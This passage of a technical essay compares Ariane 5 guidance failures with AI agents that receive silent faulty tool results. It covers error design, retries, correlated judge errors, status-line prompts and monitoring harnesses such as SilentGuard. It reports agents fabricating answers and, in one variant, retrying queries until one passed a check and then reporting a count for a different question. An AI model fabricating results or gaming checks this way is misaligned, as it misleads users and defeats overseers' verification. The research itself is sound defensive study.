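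Flights 502 and 503 are weak evidence that the new exception handling works. Le Lann points out that alignment was off after lift-off on both flights, so correcting the alignment software cannot explain their success. BH could not overflow in flight, so the handler for that exception never ran.

Two later failures began in other parts of the launcher. The launch company Arianespace traced a low orbit in July 2001 to the upper stage's propulsion (SpaceNews, 2001). In December 2002, the first anomaly was in the main engine's cooling circuit, according to SpaceDaily's *Arianespace Releases Initial Information On Flight 157* (2002).

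The inertial units were involved again when flight VA241 went off course on 25 January 2018, but this time they had not failed. The mission required them to be aligned to an azimuth, or compass direction, of 70 degrees. According to ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018), both units instead received 90 degrees, the usual value for flights of this type. The launcher headed 20 degrees too far south from the first seconds. Arianespace (2018) reported that the two satellites were healthy but in an orbit inclined at 20 degrees instead of 3. The satellites had to use their own propulsion to correct it.

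A validity mark would not have helped on VA241, because the units had no fault to report. Having a second unit did not help either, because both had the same wrong value, 90, which was hard to notice because it was so ordinary. The standard quality checks missed it, and ESA notes that the simulator test before each launch could not verify a few parameters because of their nature.

### Rules for tool output

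When an AI agent's tool fails, it should likewise report the error in a separate status field and omit the data field. The error should have a type that a program can check, because the right response depends on the type. An agent can retry after a timeout, correct an invalid input, or ask the user about a missing permission. The tool should also describe the error in the text that the model reads, in case the harness drops the status field.

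Suppose again that a user asks how many orders customer 1042 placed in September. The field names and numbers here are invented.

| Situation | Misleading result | Safer result |
|---|---|---|
| The service is unavailable | `{"order_count": 0}` | `{"error": {"type": "unavailable", "retry": true}}` |
| The tool received 50 of 83 orders | `{"order_count": 50}` | `{"state": "partial", "orders_received": 50, "orders_expected": 83}` |
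| The customer number is unknown | `{"orders": []}` | `{"error": {"type": "unknown_customer"}}` |
| The customer placed no orders | `{"orders": []}` | `{"state": "complete", "order_count": 0}` |

The safer versions separate an unknown customer from a customer without orders, and they reserve zero for a count that really is zero.

A partial result should include how much the tool received and, if the tool can find out, how much it expected. The label should also stay with the number. If a tool receives 50 of 83 orders and an agent copies the 50 from a field named `order_count` into a later call, nothing in that call shows that 33 orders are missing. A field name like `orders_received` is more likely to keep the meaning clear, though an agent can still drop the name, much as `fmax` drops a NaN.

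A stricter design would return an error unless the agent explicitly requested partial data. The results of Kaynar and colleagues support this design when the agent has another route to the answer. Otherwise, clearly labelled partial data may be more useful than a refusal. Neither design will prevent every mistake, since the weakest model in that experiment often fabricated even after a clear refusal.

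Default values need the most care because they leave no trace. If a weather tool has nine readings of 20 degrees and enters 0 for a missing tenth, the average is 18 degrees, which looks normal. With NaN in the tenth place, the average would be NaN, and someone would have to find out why. Typical values are no safer than zeros, as the azimuth on VA241 showed. A required field should start empty, so that work cannot continue until someone supplies the value for that case.

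## Checks, retries and second models on the receiving side

A failing component may not label its output correctly, so the receiver needs its own checks. For the flight computer, the simplest check would have been a limit on how much the launcher's reported attitude could change in one 72-millisecond data cycle.

### A limit on the rate of change

The table shows two possible limits applied to the invented readings used earlier, in which the last good measurement was 8.10 degrees. A limit of 0.36 degrees per cycle allows the launcher to turn at up to 5 degrees per second, and a limit of 1 degree per cycle allows up to about 14.

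| Next reading | Change in one cycle | Limit of 0.36° | Limit of 1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure code A, read as 25.34° | 17.24° | Rejected | Rejected |
| Failure code B, read as 9.00° | 0.90° | Rejected | Accepted |
| True reading during a turn at 6° per second | 0.43° | Rejected | Accepted |
| Damaged gyro, drifting by 1° per second | 0.07° | Accepted | Accepted |
| Frozen output | 0° | Accepted | Accepted |

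The tight limit catches both codes, but it also rejects a true measurement if a gust turns the launcher slightly faster than the designers expected. The loose limit avoids that mistake but misses code B. Neither limit catches a slow drift or a frozen value, since these change less than a correct reading might.

The 1-degree limit accepts a window of 2 degrees out of 360, so it would let through about one random bit pattern in 180. But failure codes are not random, and programmers often number faults from 1 upwards. On the scale in this example, every integer from 0 to 182 reads as an angle of less than 1 degree. A launcher that has just left the pad points almost straight up, so a small code would pass as a plausible attitude.

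The designer also has to choose what to compare the next reading with, because a stopped unit may leave the same code on the databus for many cycles. If the program compares each reading with the one before, code A fails the check once and then passes 72 milliseconds later, because the second copy shows no change. If the program compares each reading with the last accepted value and allows 1 more degree for each cycle since then, code A passes after 18 cycles, or 1.3 seconds. A fixed allowance would keep code A out permanently, but it could also reject healthy data from the backup if the launcher had turned by more than a degree in the meantime. It is safer to stop using a unit after one or two rejections and switch to the other.

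Flight 501 had no working unit to switch to, so even if the flight program had rejected the diagnostic pattern, it would have had nothing to steer by.

### Asking again

Tool results rarely arrive as a steady series, so an AI agent usually has no previous reading to compare with. It can often repeat the call, but whether that helps depends on how long the fault lasts. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, each retry had a 50% chance of clearing a temporary fault, so two retries would succeed 75% of the time and three 87.5%. If the fault is lasting, every retry returns the same result.

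Dip and colleagues measured this with "blind retry", in which the harness sends every call twice and keeps the second reply. They used ToolMaze, a set of multi-step workflows from another research group, and varied how long a silent fault lasted.

| Duration of the fault | Tasks completed without retry | Tasks completed with blind retry |
|---|---|---|
| First call only | 39.9% | 60.4% |
| First two calls | 32.5% | 56.0% |
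| Every call | 25.6% | 27.0% |

In their own benchmark, where every fault was permanent, agents gave wrong answers in 74.4% of runs with blind retry and 74.0% without it. On real research databases that ignore a misnamed filter, the rates were 89.5% with blind retry and 89.8% without it.

Blind retry did better than the researchers had predicted in writing beforehand. On faults that affected only the first call, it beat their own method, SilentGuard, by 60.4% to 47.6%. But it also repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, against 0.24 for SilentGuard. Blind retry therefore suits lookups, which are harmless to repeat, much better than actions.

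On Ariane 5, switching to the backup unit was a kind of retry, and the overflow was a lasting fault.

### A second model as reviewer

Developers also use a second model, or a second copy of the same one, to review an agent's work. Dip and colleagues tested a reviewer that used the same model as the agent. It checked each tool call before the call ran and could send it back up to five times. Agents with this reviewer answered wrongly in 73.8% of runs with a silent fault, compared with 74.0% for agents with no guard.

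This reviewer had little chance of helping, because it checked the call before the reply existed. The fault was in the service, so the call itself could be correct. The researchers also tested a judge that read the reply. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to judge seven agents, six of which ran on other models. With the judge's verdict given as advice, 71.7% of answers were wrong, and 70.8% were still wrong when the harness blocked every reply that the judge found suspect.

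A different model did hardly any better because neither a person nor a model can tell from a plausible count alone that it is wrong. When the researchers also showed the judge the results of extra queries to the same service, and the harness blocked whatever the judge flagged, wrong answers fell to 6.1%. The judge was the same in both tests, so the improvement came from the extra query results.

Review can work without extra queries if the reply itself shows the fault. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* includes a component that has a model judge whether a tool's reply accomplished what the user wanted fully, partly or not at all. The component is meant for replies such as "Service under maintenance" sent with a success code. The toolkit's developers report that, in a test on database queries, adding this review nearly doubled one measure of success and reduced the number of steps agents needed.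 The measure is an average over subsets of the data and also gives credit for partly accomplished queries.

### How often models make the same mistakes

When a fault is visible, a second model adds protection only if it detects faults that the first one misses. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that language models, even those from different companies, make many of the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Accurate models agreed on wrong answers more than weak ones did, even after the researchers controlled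 for shared companies and similar sizes. When one model graded another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

The overlap can be larger in a narrow subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

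A second measure, error correlation, depends only on whether two models fail on the same items. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

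A short calculation shows what this means for a reviewer. Let two judges each be wrong on 8% of items:

- With independent errors, both are wrong on 0.08² = 0.64% of items.
- With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8% of items.

The second judge would then repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Joint errors in this example are about 7.4 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent, close to the 7.7 times that Hossain and colleagues measured.

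The same quantity gives a rough value for a whole panel. If n judges have an average error correlation r, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to a panel of models from seven families that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table compares that panel with three that Hossain and colleagues tested.

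| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

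Adding judges cannot raise the result above 1/r, which is about 2.6 for Kohli's panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of their shared errors may be defensible, though, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct.

The last column measures information, and a panel that provides more of it can still be less accurate. The mixed panel of 11 is worth more independent judges than the three frontier models, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of items, compared with 93.3% for theirs. The figures suggest that using a second model from another company is weak protection against shared errors. Errors of frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small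 open one was only 0.07, so a weaker reviewer may add more new information, along with more mistakes of its own.

Older models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

None of these experiments tested whether models overlook the same faulty tool results. The nearest evidence comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which compared the defects that reviewers found. It measured overlap as the number of findings two reviews shared, divided by the number that either review made. The overlap was 52.2% for two reviews by the same model and 37% to 46% for reviews by different models, so switching models reduced it only moderately. The separately written programs of the 1980s showed a similar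 pattern, failing together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

### Naming a failure state

The agent's own model can handle tool failures better if its instructions cover them. Sethi and colleagues added a short instruction to their deployment prompt. Before answering, the model had to write one line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. It had to choose FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value, and the instruction listed the usual cases, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text.

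Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or from 97 to 6 of the 688 test items. The model improved on 92 items and got worse on one. Two weaker instructions show that telling the model to check is not enough:

| Change to the deployment prompt | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Add an instruction to verify the result | 6.54% |
| Replace the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify the result | 4.51% |
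| Add the status line | 0.87% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. This is plausible, but the successful instruction also lists the kinds of unusable content, and that list may account for part of the gain. The paper does not print the two weaker instructions, so readers cannot check whether they included a similar list.

Adding the same text to the instructions of three agent frameworks also worked, though less well. The dishonest rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's instructions and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. With CrewAI's, it fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the subject areas that the researchers held out for the final test.

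The status line also helps the harness, which can find it with a simple text search. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its response was an honest report in more than 99% of cases, but it fabricated in almost half of the cases where it left the line out. A carefully designed harness would therefore treat a missing line as a failure.

The tool failed on every item in the benchmark, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. The study does not report how often the instruction makes a model reject a good result, and a company would need to measure that before relying on the instruction. The instruction also works only if the model detects the fault, so it cannot be expected to help when the faulty output looks like an ordinary number.

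### A monitor that checks the answer against the data

Kaynar and colleagues put part of the checking into ordinary code. Their monitor has two parts. After an error has appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and may give the agent advice, up to five times per run. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies these checks:

1. If the answer is a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows that the tools returned.
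2. For other values, code looks for the main figures in the tool results and objects if none of them appears there.
3. If the answer contains no figure that code can check, the agent has to restate it.
4. Only then does a model check whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

After an objection, the agent can still revise its answer and submit it once more, so a mistaken objection need not ruin a correct answer. The researchers chose this design after an early version, which asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, performed poorly. Of that version's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

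With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the model's check in the last step, fabrication was 13.4%. Correct answers rose most for the two Llama agents, from 19% to 39% for the smaller and from 33% to 55% for the larger. Some of that gain may come from a much stronger model's advice rather than from the checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

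The monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1% when data was partial. It took no action in 224 of the 324 runs with this type of fault. The earlier example of the half-empty sales table shows why. No error appeared, so the step-by-step review never began. The final check would not have helped either, because code that adds up the same half of the table gets the same wrong total.

Recalculation can confirm that the agent used its data correctly, but not that the data are complete. Confirming completeness requires a fact from outside the reply, such as the number of rows the table should have.

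### SilentGuard and the count identity

SilentGuard, the method Dip and colleagues propose, gets such facts by sending the service further queries. It also has the harness make the final decision on whether the agent may use the result.

Its main check is an identity that must hold for any correct count. Every record that meets condition A either meets condition B or does not, so:

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

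In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent has to count how many of the 400 samples in a catalogue both passed quality control (A) and came from a tumour (B). The numbers below are invented. Of these samples, 240 passed quality control, and 90 of those came from a tumour.

| What the catalogue does | A and B | A and not B | A | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies both conditions | 90 | 150 | 240 | 90 + 150 = 240, so it passes |
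| Ignores condition B | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 + 240 = 480, so it fails |
| Counts "tumour-adjacent" samples as tumour samples | 110 | 130 | 240 | 110 + 130 = 240, so it passes, although 110 is wrong |
| Applies both conditions, but 10 samples have no recorded type | 90 | 140 | 240 | 90 + 140 = 230, so it fails, although 90 is right |

An agent that saw only the reply "240" would have no reason to doubt it. The two extra queries expose the ignored filter because the catalogue returns the same count, 240, for tumour samples, non-tumour samples and all samples. The harness repeats the test for each condition, so a request with three conditions takes six extra queries.

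The last two rows show the limits of the identity. A fault that moves records from one group to the other doesn't change the sum. Missing values break the sum even though the count is correct, so the method requires every record to have a value. The identity held on all 25 queries that the researchers tried on real databases, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

When a count fails the check, the harness sends the query again. If the second count also fails, the harness removes the number from the reply and sends the agent a notice that the count could not be verified. The agent may try another query, but the harness accepts a final answer only if the count has passed the check. After rejecting two answers, the harness reports that the count cannot be determined.

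### Warning the agent or withholding the number

Dip and colleagues compared this with two less strict uses of the same check. In one, the harness left the number in place and attached a warning. In the other, the prompt also allowed the agent to answer that it could not determine the count. The table gives the share of wrong answers in runs with a silent fault.

| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain | Number withheld |
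|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven open models | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

The warning had little effect on what the open models reported. With an earlier version, their stated confidence dropped from 1.00 to 0.43 and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the agent still reported the doubtful count in 64.4% of the warned runs. Permission to abstain made a large difference, as the named failure state did for Sethi and colleagues, but only when combined with the check. A general caution that allowed abstaining left 73.3% of answers wrong. Even with both the check and permission to abstain, the result ranged from 0% to 59% across the open models.

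GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest error rate of the three frontier models without a guard but responded best to the warning. However, the warning also reduced correct answers on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8% across the three models. When the harness withheld failed counts instead, the models answered 98.1% of these tasks correctly, and their average error rate on faulty tasks fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. Telling the models to run the check themselves also reduced wrong answers, to 4.5%, but they then got only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks right and apparently refused most of the others.

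The harness's removal of the failed count also matters. In a variant that accepted only verified counts but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of the open models' answers and 33.9% of the frontier models' answers were wrong. About half of the open models' wrong answers came from agents that tried other queries until one passed, then reported that query's count even though it answered a different question.

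All three frontier models come from OpenAI. They ran on the internal platform of the biotechnology company Genentech, which all three researchers list as an affiliation, and company policy prevents releasing the logs from those runs. Without the logs, others cannot recount these results, though they can repeat the tests with the published code.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. In 95.8% of the runs with a fault, the seven open models said that the count could not be determined. Correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost answers probably came from one type of fault, in which the catalogue mishandled "not". The agent's own count was often right in these runs, but the harness's extra queries failed and it withheld the number.

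The 1.7% also applies to faults that the check was built to catch. The researchers later wrote six new types of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that satisfied the identity. SilentGuard catches only 2.8% of cases in which a service gives false but consistent answers to every query. As with an inertial unit, comparing a source only with itself cannot reveal an error present in all its output.

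Trying to recover the right count carries a different risk. In a variant called auto-repair, the harness recalculated a failed count by another route. This worked well on the faults it was designed for, with 57.3% correct and 3.0% wrong. On the 216 tasks with new faults, it released 102 wrong counts, including 49 marked as verified, which a user would trust more than an ordinary wrong answer.

Recovery worked better when the harness caught the mistake before sending the request. In tests on nine real research databases, agents received documentation with one wrong filter name. The harness compared each request with the service's published list of parameters and rejected unknown names, so the agent could correct its query. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%, and wrong ones fell from 89.8% to 21.3%. Checking names against the list did as well here as the full method, but it did not help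 when the name was right and the date format was wrong. For that fault, the harness tested whether changing the filter's value changed the count. Wrong answers fell from 97.1% to 20.0%, but correct answers made up only 2.9%.

The extra queries take time. A guarded run with a fault lasted 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 seconds without a guard. That is tolerable for a research question, but on a launcher it would span hundreds of data cycles.

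### Stopping and reporting

Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on what a wrong answer costs. Dip and colleagues give one point for each correct answer, subtract a penalty for each wrong one and count "cannot be determined" as zero:

score = correct − penalty × wrong

On the main benchmark, an unguarded agent scores 16.4 − 74.0 × penalty and SilentGuard scores 2.4 − 1.7 × penalty, where the penalty is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. The break-even penalty is about 0.2 on this benchmark and about 0.54 on the new fault types. In these tests, withholding is therefore the better choice once a wrong answer does slightly more than half as much harm as a correct one does good. For a bank balance or a medical result, the harm is usually far greater.

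The formula works for these agents because an unanswered question leaves the user roughly where they started, able to wait for the service to recover, look elsewhere or ask a person. A launcher in flight has no neutral outcome, so "cannot be determined" would score as low as a wrong answer.

How strict a check should be also depends on what is lost when it rejects good data. The user loses one answer if an agent's harness rejects a good result, but the launcher is lost if a flight program rejects good data from its last working unit. The flight program should therefore keep doubtful readings as a last resort, just as with data that a unit has itself marked as doubtful.

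Some agent tasks lie between these cases. For example, an agent may have paid for a flight before its hotel search starts to return doubtful results. Stopping does not undo the payment, but the agent can report what it has booked and what it could not confirm, and let the user decide what to do next.
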